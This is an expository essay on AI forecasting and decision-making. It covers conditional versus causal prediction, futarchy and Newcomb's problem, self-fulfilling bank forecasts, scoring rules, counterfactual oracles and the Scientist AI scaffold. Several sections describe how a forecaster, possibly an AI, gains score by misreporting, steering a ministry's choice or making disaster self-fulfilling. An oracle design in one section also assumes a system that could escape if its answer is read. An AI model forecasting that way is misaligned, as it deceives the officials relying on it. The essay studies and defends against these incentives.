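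A border policy is much harder to assess, because each country adopts it for its own reasons and often only once. Bengio and colleagues assume that a growing dataset eventually reveals as much about the correct causal model as observable facts can, but for some policies that may be too little to tell whether they help. A single figure would then hide that the answer came mainly from the prior. The ministry would do better to ask for the answer under each causal story, along with that story's probability, as in the breakdown of the two hospital reports.

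### Actions that officials almost never take

Learning that someone took an action is most informative when the action is rare. Ministries seldom close every school in the country, and when they do, something has usually alarmed them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 past outbreaks looked catastrophic from the start, and ministries closed schools in 9 of those 20 but in only 1 of the other 980. In the catastrophic-looking outbreaks, the chance of an epidemic is 60% with closure and 90% without. In the others, it is 10% with closure and 20% without.

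| | Schools close | Schools stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic, conditioning on the decision | 55% | 21% |
| Chance of an epidemic, intervening | 11% | 21% |

Closure roughly halves the risk, but conditioning on closure makes it appear to more than double the risk. The 55% is high mostly because ministries acted on the outbreaks that alarmed them.

An official who knows that the outbreak she faces looks ordinary can say so in the question, and the predictor should then answer 10% or 20%. If she leaves this out, the predictor will infer from "the ministry closes the schools" that the ministry has probably seen something alarming. That is a reasonable conclusion for an outsider, but she knows it is false.

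The 10% still rests on a single closure. If no ministry had ever closed schools in an ordinary outbreak, there would be no direct data for estimating it. If the predictor were certain that the ministry would not close schools, the conditional probability would be undefined. A causal model would still give an answer for do(close schools), but the answer would have to be based on something similar to a closure. School holidays are a good candidate, because their timing depends on the calendar rather than the infection. The ministry would then be assuming that children behave in an emergency closure much as they do in the holidays, which is doubtful but can be investigated.

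### The dispute over conditional prediction markets

The same problem has divided people who want to use betting markets to make policy. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. In a conditional market, the organisers refund all bets unless some condition holds. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. For example, a company's board could run one market on the share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the share price if it keeps him.

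In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that these markets estimate conditional probabilities, while a decision needs causal ones. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk only slightly, if at all. A market can go wrong in the same way. Firing Elon Musk might slightly raise Tesla's share price. But if the chair of the board were rumoured to hate him and want to ruin him, firing him would make the rumour more credible, and traders would expect her to damage the company in other ways too.

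*Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made this point in 2015, with an example about an American presidential election. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* explains that the markets estimate what happens in worlds where an event occurs, which may differ from what would happen if someone made it occur.

Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if the board promised to follow the market, which would make its private motives irrelevant. In the example given, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When trading ends, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. A trader who expects the truth about B to come out before then has reason to pay more than 60 cents for a contract on it. If B always lands heads, other traders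 will push its price up and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. B can therefore have the higher price even though it is less likely to land heads.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Bolton Bailey set up such a market on the prediction site Manifold. Twenty-four hours before trading closed, he revealed the truth about coin B. Before the reveal, traders priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but by the close the prices reflected the causal facts.

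Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are badly biased, but he thinks organisers can avoid the bias. It arises when new information comes out after traders set prices but before someone decides. His remedies include letting people with inside information trade and announcing when a decision is about to be made. If the organisers don't know when they will decide, they can hold a market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he says that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices don't reflect.

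The treatment figures went wrong in the same way, because the doctors knew who was severely ill and the figures for all patients did not account for severity. Hanson and Dynomight agree about the mechanism but disagree about how often organisers can get everything relevant into the price before anyone acts on it. That seems realistic for a scheduled budget vote, but much less so for Dynomight's example of a president ordering a no-fly zone, where the order would itself be new information about his mood.

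Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can fix the problem if organisers cancel the bets whenever the price is too low. A cancelled bet returns the trader's money whatever the coin would have done. Two traders who agree about the cases in which the bet goes ahead should therefore pay the same price, even if they disagree about the other cases and so about the effect of flipping the coin. Commenters on Dynomight's post replied that a trader whose own bid pushes the price over the threshold cannot treat the flip as new information, because the trader caused it. This makes the market less likely to choose the wrong coin, but it does not make the prices of unlikely options reliable.

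A predictor that learns only from what happened is missing the same evidence that the traders are, even though it places no bets. Its data show how patients fared after doctors treated them, but not how those same patients would have fared without treatment. Whether a forecaster would gain by misreporting is a separate question.

Randomising some decisions would make conditional probabilities match causal ones. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* quotes a version from Dynomight in which the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker does as she likes. On 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides. The coin toss reveals nothing about anyone's motives, so the two probabilities are equal. The drawback is that one decision in 20 is made without using anything people know. Commenters also disagreed about how much it would cost to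 attract traders to a market that usually cancels their bets. The method also works only if the decision-maker agrees to it, so a company could not use it to learn what would happen if a rival sued.

If the ministry cannot vaccinate every school at once, it could randomise the order by drawing lots. That would give it experimental results for the next version of the predictor without denying the vaccine to anyone who could have had it sooner.

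### Newcomb's problem

In all these cases, the causal probability is the right one to act on if it can be found. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, may be an exception.

A being that predicts people's choices very well has filled two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The being has already made its prediction and left. Should the player take only the opaque box or both?

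Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), recommends the action with the highest expected value, calculated from the probability of each outcome given that action. If the being is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, and it does so whenever the being is right more than 50.05% of the time.

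Causal decision theory uses fixed weights, as the do-operator does in the treatment example. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the player lists the ways outcomes might depend on the choice, weights each by how likely it is, and uses the same weights for every choice. Let p be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

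The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million. Defenders of causal decision theory expect this too, and would bet on it if watching someone else play. It seems odd to call a method of choosing rational if its followers can foresee ending up poor. Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978 that if someone predicts irrational behaviour and rewards it richly, irrational people will get rich. On their view, a player who finds the opaque box empty was never going to get the million, and would have left with nothing by taking only that box.

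The argument for taking both boxes is that the player can no longer change what is in them. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both, whether or not the million was there. Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, if a gene caused both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, giving up would be good news about the smoker's genes but would not change them.

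Ellery Eells developed a good defense of evidential theory against the smoking case in the early 1980s. The gene affects the choice by giving people a taste for smoking, and a smoker can notice that taste. Once she has taken it into account, she learns nothing more about her genes from her decision. Similarly, a doctor who knows that her patient is severely ill compares 40% with 50%, and treatment is the right choice under both theories. Lewis objected that people who do not fully know their own motives need good advice too.

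This reply explains why the treatment example does not refute evidential decision theory. It also helps explain why, as a commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* noticed, conditional and causal markets disagree all the time about everyday decisions on which the two theories agree. Traders usually know less than the person deciding, so they can learn something from her decision even when she does not. A predictor that advises a ministry is often in the traders' position.

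The commenter also worked out how the randomised markets would behave in Newcomb's problem. If the being can't foresee the random choices, the only stable result is that both markets price the million at zero and the player takes both boxes. If it can foresee them, the price goes to 100% for taking one box and zero for taking two, and the player takes one. Randomising therefore removes the link between choice and prediction only if nobody can predict the random draw.

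An honest predictor can report both the probability of the million given that the player takes one box and the probability if something outside the player forces that choice. Both can be correct, so the predictor does not have to take sides. A ministry could face a mild version of the problem if airlines used a copy of its predictor to anticipate its decisions, and cut flights weeks ahead whenever they expected border screening. A decision to screen would then be evidence that fewer infected travellers had arrived. But the airlines would already have cut or kept those flights by the time the ministry decided, so choosing to screen would not affect whether they were cut.

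## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts. For example, if a newspaper prints a predictor's estimate that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. Forecasts of inflation and elections can also be performative, as can almost any forecast that a ministry requests because it intends to act on the answer.

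### A bank whose depositors read the forecast

Let q be the published probability that the bank fails, and suppose that publishing it makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.6q. (The bank figures throughout are illustrative.) Publishing 50% frightens enough depositors to make the true probability 40%, so 50% is too high, while publishing 10% makes it 16%, so 10% is too low. Only 25% is still correct after depositors have read it, because q = 0.25 is the only solution of q = 0.1 + 0.6q. Such a prediction is called a fixed point.

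The Brier score rewards the true estimate when a report doesn't affect the outcome. The table shows what happens when it does.

| Published probability | True probability after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who wants the best score will announce that the bank cannot fail, even though it then has a 10% chance of failing. With p as the true probability and q as the reported one, the expected score is again p(1 − p) + (q − p)², but here the report affects both terms. Reporting zero adds 0.01 to the second term but calms depositors enough to cut the first from 0.1875 to 0.09. Forecasters can score better on events that are nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, so they have an incentive to make events more certain.

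The false report happens to help the bank, lowering its chance of failing from 25% to 10%. But suppose a weaker bank's probability of failure is 0.3 + 0.6q. Its fixed point is 0.75, which again scores 0.1875. Reporting that this bank is certain to fail raises its chance of failing from 75% to 90% and scores 0.1, so the same forecaster would now make failure more likely.

### Several honest reports, or none

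Suppose instead that depositors care only whether the published figure is at least one half. If it is lower, the bank fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise with probability 0.9. Publishing either 0.1 or 0.9 is then correct, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, the lowest possible. Honesty does not determine which to publish, although the bank is nine times as likely to fail under one as under the other. If the panic brought the bank down 95% of the time, a forecaster would get a better expected score, about 0.05, by publishing 0.95 and causing the panic.

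The forecaster's record would not reveal a problem, since about nine in ten of the banks given a 90% chance of failure would fail. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, describe the same problem in employment services that allocate training by predicted risk. If an office withholds training from people at high risk of long-term unemployment, many of them stay unemployed, and the predictions look accurate. Officials may conclude that nothing could have gone differently. In Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin had found that high-risk workers were less likely to get places in the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most.

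Unlike the depositors, a government might respond to a high forecast by making failure less likely. In one hypothetical case, it rescues any bank whose published chance of failure is at least 50%, which cuts the true chance from 90% to 10%. Every report below 50% is then too low and every other report is too high, so no honest report exists. A report of exactly 50% gets the best score, although the true chance of failure is then 10%.

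This happens only because the response jumps at one half. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a continuous response always has at least one fixed point. If moving the forecast by one percentage point always moves the true probability by less than a fixed fraction of a percentage point, there is exactly one fixed point. Stronger responses can have several. In the paper's example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points.

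Oesterheld and colleagues treat a fixed point as the standard of honesty because it is the only forecast that readers can rely on once it is public. They add that people might want a system to prefer good fixed points to bad ones, or ideally not to consider how to influence the world at all.

### What better scoring rules can achieve

The first bank is not unusual. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, there is some response whose single fixed point does not get the best score. They also considered responses drawn at random from smooth curves. Under fairly mild conditions, a report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both a fixed point and the report with the best score.

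The misreport shrinks when the forecast has less influence. If the true probability is 0.2 + 0.2q, the fixed point is still 25%, but the best-scoring report is about 17%, which makes the true probability about 23%. Under the Brier score, the gap between the report and the true probability is at most the strength of the influence (here 0.2) times the report's distance from 50%.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found that other scoring rules do much better. If the forecast's influence has a known limit, then for any margin of error there is a proper scoring rule that keeps the best report within that margin of the truth. The size of a misreport depends on how much the forecaster gains by changing the event's probability and how heavily the rule penalises inaccuracy. A rule that keeps reports nearly honest must make the penalty large compared with the gain at every probability,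 which requires the stakes to grow exponentially from one end of the probability scale to the other.

Such a rule would be hard to use. It might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accurate forecasts near 67% and a few cents for accurate forecasts near 50%. An AI model trained with the rule might be much worse at estimating probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves this kind of near-honesty has the same defect, which gets exponentially worse as the tolerance shrinks.

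With three or more outcomes, such as a bank surviving, failing or being taken over, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. Splitting the bank question into three yes-or-no questions and adding up the scores would not help if the reported probabilities have to sum to one, because the total is still a proper score for all three outcomes.

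Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated how far off the reports would be. They generated 1,000 random linear responses for questions with five outcomes and found the best report under the Brier score for 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The distance between the report and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, roughly what results from moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. These results show that large errors are possible, but not how common they would be in practice, because real audiences may respond much less than these random ones.

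Another approach is to punish misreporting directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an expert who may be fined after an audit, which is more likely to catch larger misreports. The first bank fits one of Chan's two models, in which the probability moves from its original value towards the forecast. If the expected fine is five times the squared difference between the report and 25%, the best report rises from zero to about 22%. Larger fines bring it closer to 25%, but under a strictly proper scoring rule no finite fine makes the best report equal the original probability unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

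Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed salary instead of grading the forecasts. The expert may still be fined after an audit, so the only way to earn more is to report the truth, which reduces the expected fine. But the auditor must be able to tell how far the report was from the true probability, and an auditor who knew that would have little need for the expert. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm.

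The audit enforces a somewhat different kind of honesty, because Chan compares the report with the outcome's probability before publication. In the other model, confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory seems assured. If the candidate starts with a 90% chance of winning, the expert is supposed to report 90%. Publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 64%, so a forecast that is honest by Chan's standard is wrong by the time anyone can use it.

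### Self-fulfilling forecasts without an aim

A forecaster who reports zero for the first bank chooses both the report and its effect on whether the bank fails. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest procedures that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while fitting the forecast to them. In one, the forecaster repeatedly publishes a figure, observes how often banks fail after it, and publishes that frequency next time. If the initial forecast for the first bank is zero, the next four would be 10%, 16%, 19.6% and 21.8%, and later ones would approach 25%. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market comes close to a fixed point if each trader is a small part of it.

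These procedures remove the reward for misreporting, but their final forecast may depend on chance. When depositors react only to whether the forecast is at least one half, a first forecast below one half leads to 10%, and any other leads to 90%. In the example of the government that rescues banks, the forecasts alternate between 90% and 10% forever.

A forecaster can therefore settle on a self-fulfilling prediction of disaster without having disaster, or even a good score, as its goal. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post about an imagined machine called the Predict-O-Matic, describes how this could happen by accident. The operators keep asking the same question, and the machine takes its own previous answer into account each time. The answers change until one makes itself true, and after that they stay the same. Two machines without self-awareness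 could do the same if each receives the other's forecasts.

The post also suggests that this could happen within a single forecast. Suppose a model has learned that some other predictor is always right, and it revises its forecast to make it consistent. The model gives a low probability to any future in which that predictor makes a mistake, so it keeps changing either the prediction or the events until they agree. In a later comment, the author was less sure that this would always happen, because a revision that fixes one part of the forecast may make another inconsistent. The mechanism still seems plausible for a model trained on text that treats AI forecasts as reliable.

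*Predictors as Agents* originally made the stronger claim that a powerful model trained only for accuracy would choose the fixed point on which it scored best. In its example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice and consults a predictor. If the predictor forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace and she does. The paper claimed the model would choose whichever outcome was easier to predict.

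The author has since retracted this argument. If a model gives one self-fulfilling prediction 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the outcomes it learns from will occur in the same proportions. Training to match those outcomes therefore does not shift the model towards the easier prediction, though the author expects simpler self-fulfilling predictions to start with more weight. The correction applies to models that learn to match data, but a system rewarded directly for its score, like the forecaster in the table, would still gain by choosing the easier outcome.

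A self-fulfilling forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model has an aim. Investigators would learn more by checking whether the model consistently favours one kind of outcome across many questions that each have several fixed points and, if it does, whether simplicity or the starting point explains the pattern.

### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

A forecaster gains nothing by influencing readers if it is graded only on forecasts that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes such a forecaster, called a counterfactual oracle. The paper deliberately assumes the worst case, a superintelligent system that pursues reward and could escape if people read the right message.

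After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people will read the answer. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read the answer. Occasionally, in what Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event, nobody reads it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule. Because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody has read its answer, it can't increase its reward by influencing readers. It therefore does best by reporting what would happen if nobody saw its answer, provided it can't manipulate the grading system.

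One test of the idea used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A self-consistent forecast, which would come true when published, would be 10.5. As training progressed, the network's error fell to zero for the answers nobody read, but not for the answers people read.

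The experiment also illustrates the main objection, that the oracle predicts what would happen without its advice. A fund manager affected by the published forecast needs 10.5, not 6. The difference matters less for warnings. If the oracle gives an epidemic a 30% chance and the ministry prevents it by vaccinating, the forecast was still useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

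The design also limits what people can ask. The oracle learns only from erasure events, and an automatic system has to be able to grade those answers. To find out whether a treatment works, someone would have to test it even when nobody had read the oracle's answer. After an erasure, the operators also could not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict a world in which they read the second one's answer, which would bring the problem back. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures occur only in the world model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers.

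Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a second design, which limits the oracle to a short list of answers that the operators consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to send a manipulative message but does not prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Even if the only permitted answers were "under half" and "at least half", whichever one the oracle gave would prove correct for the bank with two fixed points. They say the worst questions for this design are those where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

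### Publishing as an intervention

The Scientist AI is meant to predict the world in which people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues separate what the predictor estimates from what the system publishes. The predictor estimates the Bayesian posterior, which is a single number for each well-defined question and need not be a fixed point. Inspectable code around the predictor, which they call the scaffold, determines what the system publishes.

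The scaffold treats each possible publication as an intervention, written with the do-operator. For the first bank, it could query the predictor for the probability of failure if the system publishes 10%, 25% or 90%. An accurate predictor would return 16%, 25% and 64%, respectively. Only the 25% forecast would equal the probability of failure once published, so the scaffold would publish 25%.

The predictor gains nothing by estimating zero, because the effects of its published answer do not influence its training. If the bank later fails, the developers may record the failure in the data for a future model, but they must not use it to adjust or select the current one. This restriction is part of consequence-invariant training, which does not reward a model for what its deployed answers would cause. The scoring rules could only reduce the incentive to misreport, but this training removes it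 if it works as intended.

The scaffold's answer is still only as good as the predictor's estimate of how people respond. Newspapers rarely announce a 90% chance that a particular bank will fail, and when they do, the bank is usually already in trouble, so the records are as hard to learn from as those on school closures. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. That could teach the predictor the general pattern, but it may reveal little about how frightened depositors behave.

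If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the figure closest to the probability that results from publishing it. For the bank that the government might rescue, this is 50%, which is 40 points too high once the rescue happens. A statement that no published figure can be right would serve readers better, though it might also alarm depositors. Withholding the forecast could alarm them too if they expect one every week. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option.

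### Who writes the criteria

When there are several fixed points, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people have audited. The permitted criteria include the training objective, calibration on the fixed data, how closely a forecast matches the probability that results from issuing it, and the predictor's estimates of harm. For the bank whose fixed points are 10% and 90%, both forecasts match perfectly and past calibration gives no clear reason to prefer one, but a criterion based on harm would choose 10%.

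This partly solves the problem, because people can read the rule, object to it and change it, which they could not do if the choice were hidden in a network's weights. But whoever writes the rule also influences whether the bank survives. The choice gets harder if depositors will move their money from one bank to another and either could be the one to fail. A forecast that bank A will survive and bank B will fail may then be as self-consistent as the reverse. If both failures would do equal harm, the scaffold needs another criterion, and the two banks' owners are unlikely to agree on one.

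Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers, calling it an important and very difficult normative question. They say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that theirs need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. This argument is more convincing when a scaffold chooses between two numbers than when it chooses among thousands of linked forecasts or long explanations. *Predictors as Agents* warned that the set of fixed points in a complex environment is probably very large, and that optimising over it could produce extreme outcomes. The author's retraction was about whether a predictor would do this by itself. A scaffold that searches the whole set for the least harmful forecast would do it by design, using a definition of harm that may contain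 mistakes.

Designers could instead limit the system's influence by having it publish the fixed point closest to the probability of the event without a forecast. Suppose a bank has a 70% chance of failing if no forecast is published, and its depositors again react only to whether the figure is at least one half. This rule would publish 90% and make the failure more likely, while a rule that minimises harm would publish 10% and probably save the bank. Either forecast would be honest in the sense that it would be correct once published.

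Most people would prefer to save the bank, but that rule has drawbacks too. Zezulka and Genin object that predictions chosen for their consequences express the values of whoever chose them, so they can't help people with different values settle a dispute. They propose that forecasters estimate what would happen under each available decision. The rule also relies on depositors trusting low figures, and they might stop if they learned that the system always publishes the most reassuring self-consistent figure. The 10% would then no longer be a fixed point.

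## Forecasts that decide which action is taken

Zezulka and Genin propose a separate forecast for each available decision, which also works when a government rescues endangered banks. A pair of forecasts, a 90% chance of failure without a rescue and 10% with one, is right whatever the government does, whereas no single figure could be.

This works if the forecasts affect the outcome only through the action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that no weaker condition on the causal structure guarantees that a correct set of forecasts exists. If depositors read the 90% and withdraw their money, the forecast also affects the outcome through those withdrawals, and both figures may be wrong again.

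The options also need enough detail. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant, but not each dish. A low forecast for a restaurant could lead her to order something cheap there, which would affect how much she enjoys the meal. Each forecast must also describe what would happen if the action were carried out, not what one would expect on learning that someone chose it.

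### How a forecaster can steer the choice

Suppose the ministry can adopt one of two programmes against the infection. Programme A would succeed with probability 0.5 and programme B with probability 0.25. The ministry asks a forecaster how likely each is to succeed and adopts the one with the higher forecast. Once the result is in, the ministry can grade only the forecast for that programme, because nobody will find out how the other would have done.

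The probabilities come from an example that Hudson recounts from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). The example uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The score is never above zero, and higher is better.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Ministry adopts | Chance of success | Expected score |
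|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.56 |

A forecaster who wants a good score will therefore understate A, and the ministry will adopt a programme that is half as likely to work. The false forecast of 20% for A doesn't lower the forecaster's score, because the ministry never grades it. Overstating B at just over 50% would also get the ministry to adopt B, but the ministry would then grade that forecast, and the expected score would fall back to −0.69.

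The Brier score creates the same temptation. Boeken and colleagues calculate that the honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25 and the dishonest one's is about 0.19. Both scores favour actions whose results are nearly certain, whether good or bad. This did no harm with the ministry's original figures, because vaccinating schoolchildren gave both the lowest chance of an epidemic, 12%, and the most predictable result. But suppose a more dangerous infection will cause an epidemic with probability 95% if the ministry does nothing and 50% if it vaccinates. A forecaster who wants a good score then has a strong reason to claim that vaccination is useless.

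Like the self-fulfilling bank forecasts, these forecasts would pass a calibration check, because about a quarter of the programmes rated at 25% would succeed.

Forecasters in a decision market have a further reason to mislead, because the market pays them for improving on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives the first a 60% chance of finishing on time and the second 80%. A trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader reports this, the manager hires the second developer, whose figure was already right, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead pushes the second developer's figure below 70%, the manager hires the first, and the trader profits from having corrected the first developer's figure. Traders therefore favour whichever option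 they know more about than the market does.

### What Othman and Sandholm proved

A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so that swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change any score. Othman and Sandholm showed that when a decision-maker consults one forecaster and always takes the action whose forecast she likes best, no symmetric rule can both make honesty about the chosen action the uniquely best report and leave the forecaster nothing to gain by misreporting the other actions. A decision-maker who uses a symmetric rule therefore cannot rely on getting the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth.

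Symmetry lets the decision-maker grade forecasts without specifying how much she values each outcome. Hudson notes that specifying those values in full is a famously hard part of aligning AI.

Even an asymmetric scoring rule cannot meet the stricter requirement that lying about any action lowers the forecaster's expected score. The decision-maker never tests the forecasts for the actions she rejects, so she cannot penalize errors in them. Boeken and colleagues add that the forecast for the chosen action may also be false if nobody knows how the decision-maker will react to forecasts. If honest forecasts would lead her to an action whose outcome is hard to predict, the forecaster may score better by giving false forecasts, even for the action she ends up taking.

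Researchers have avoided the result by dropping its assumptions, so that the decision-maker uses a score that reflects her values, consults more than one forecaster, or sometimes takes an action she likes less.

### Taking every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues showed that reporting honestly about every action can be a forecaster's uniquely best strategy if every action has some chance of being taken. The decision-maker creates this incentive by dividing the forecaster's score by the probability she gave to the action she took.

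Suppose the ministry adopts the programme with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. It multiplies scores for the less favoured programme by 20, which exactly makes up for scoring it so rarely. The forecaster's expected total is the sum of its expected scores on both programmes, whichever one the ministry favours. Honest forecasts have an expected total of about −1.26. Putting A at 20% lowers it to about −1.48, because the ministry now has a real chance of testing that figure.

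Chen and colleagues also proved that every action must have some chance of being taken. If an action has no chance, two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same payment for any given report, so no scoring rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own opinion.

The method has the same drawback as rolling a die to make conditional probabilities causal, since the ministry will sometimes adopt the worse programme on purpose. The ministry can make this rarer by giving that programme a smaller probability, but the multiplier on the score then grows. If the ordinary score could cost the ministry at most $100 and its budget is $10,000, each programme needs at least a 1% chance. Without a minimum probability, the amount the ministry might have to pay is unlimited. Hudson points out that in machine learning, tiny probabilities require enormous amounts of training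 data.

The decision-maker also has to keep her promise after reading the forecasts. Chen and colleagues admit that this promise is not credible from their manager, who would have to risk hiring the slower developer just to keep the forecasts honest. It is even less credible from a ministry if one of the options could kill thousands of people. In a later paper, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues accept that a decision-maker who uses this method will understand her options but can't always act on what she has learned.

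The method can still suit small, repeated decisions. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used such scores in simulations to train several agents, each with part of the information needed for a choice.

When decisions repeat, the ministry could also stop rewarding forecasters for predictable outcomes. Boeken and colleagues propose grading a forecast by its distance from the true frequency. The decision-maker estimates this distance from at least two cases per action, with a correction for chance. An honest forecaster then expects the same grade for a programme that succeeds half the time as for one that always fails, so it has no incentive to steer the ministry's choice. However, this method does not penalise lies about programmes the ministry never tries.

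### Paying the forecaster in results

The ministry could instead pay the forecaster a share of whatever it gains. If success is worth $1 million and the forecaster receives 10%, recommending A is worth $50,000 to the forecaster and recommending B only $25,000. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies payments of this kind, in which each expert receives a fixed fraction of the decision-maker's utility, a measure of how good the outcome is for her.

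Oesterheld and Conitzer are mainly interested in experts who have to spend money to find things out. An expert who gets 10% of the profit will not pay for research that costs more than 10% of the profit it adds. They looked for the payment scheme that minimises the decision-maker's worst-case shortfall, compared with what she could achieve if she controlled the experts and knew everything they knew. With n experts, the best scheme gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so a single expert gets half. Giving away a share matters less when the expert is an AI model, since its training reward is not money taken from the ministry.

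Paying for results does not reward accurate probabilities, because the forecaster earns the same from A whether it puts A's chance of success at 50% or 90%. Boeken and colleagues show that the decision-maker can fix this with a small bonus for accuracy, provided she knows a minimum difference in value between any two actions. In the example, the programmes differ by 0.25 on a scale where success is worth 1. A bonus of at most 0.2 would therefore reward an accurate probability for A without making it worthwhile to steer the ministry to B.

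A more serious difficulty is that the ministry must assign a numerical value to every outcome. That is easy for a company that only wants profit, but a ministry has to weigh deaths against lost schooling, and the forecaster will exploit any mistake in the weights. Hudson adds that the outcome might change the decision-maker's values or her ability to report them. A forecaster rewarded according to her reported satisfaction could gain from either change.

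Under this method, the forecaster is also no longer a pure predictor. Because it earns a share of the results, it has an incentive to choose its words for their effect on officials, so the ministry would be relying on it to have the right goal.

### Grading forecasters against each other

Hudson's 2024 preprint keeps the symmetric score and a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best, but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. The decision-maker, whom Hudson calls optimistic, judges each action only by its most favourable forecast.

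The table applies this to the two programmes, with true probabilities of 50% for A and 25% for B.

| First forecaster (A, B) | Second forecaster (A, B) | Ministry adopts | First one's expected score | Second one's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 50%, 70% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.43 | +0.43 |

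If both forecasters understate A, the ministry adopts B, as it did with a single forecaster. But B's predictability no longer helps either of them, because it improves both accuracies equally and subtracting one from the other cancels the gain. Either forecaster can do better by reporting A honestly. The ministry, being optimistic, then adopts A, and the honest forecaster beats its rival by 0.22. Overstating B also fails, because the ministry adopts B and scores the false figure against an honest one.

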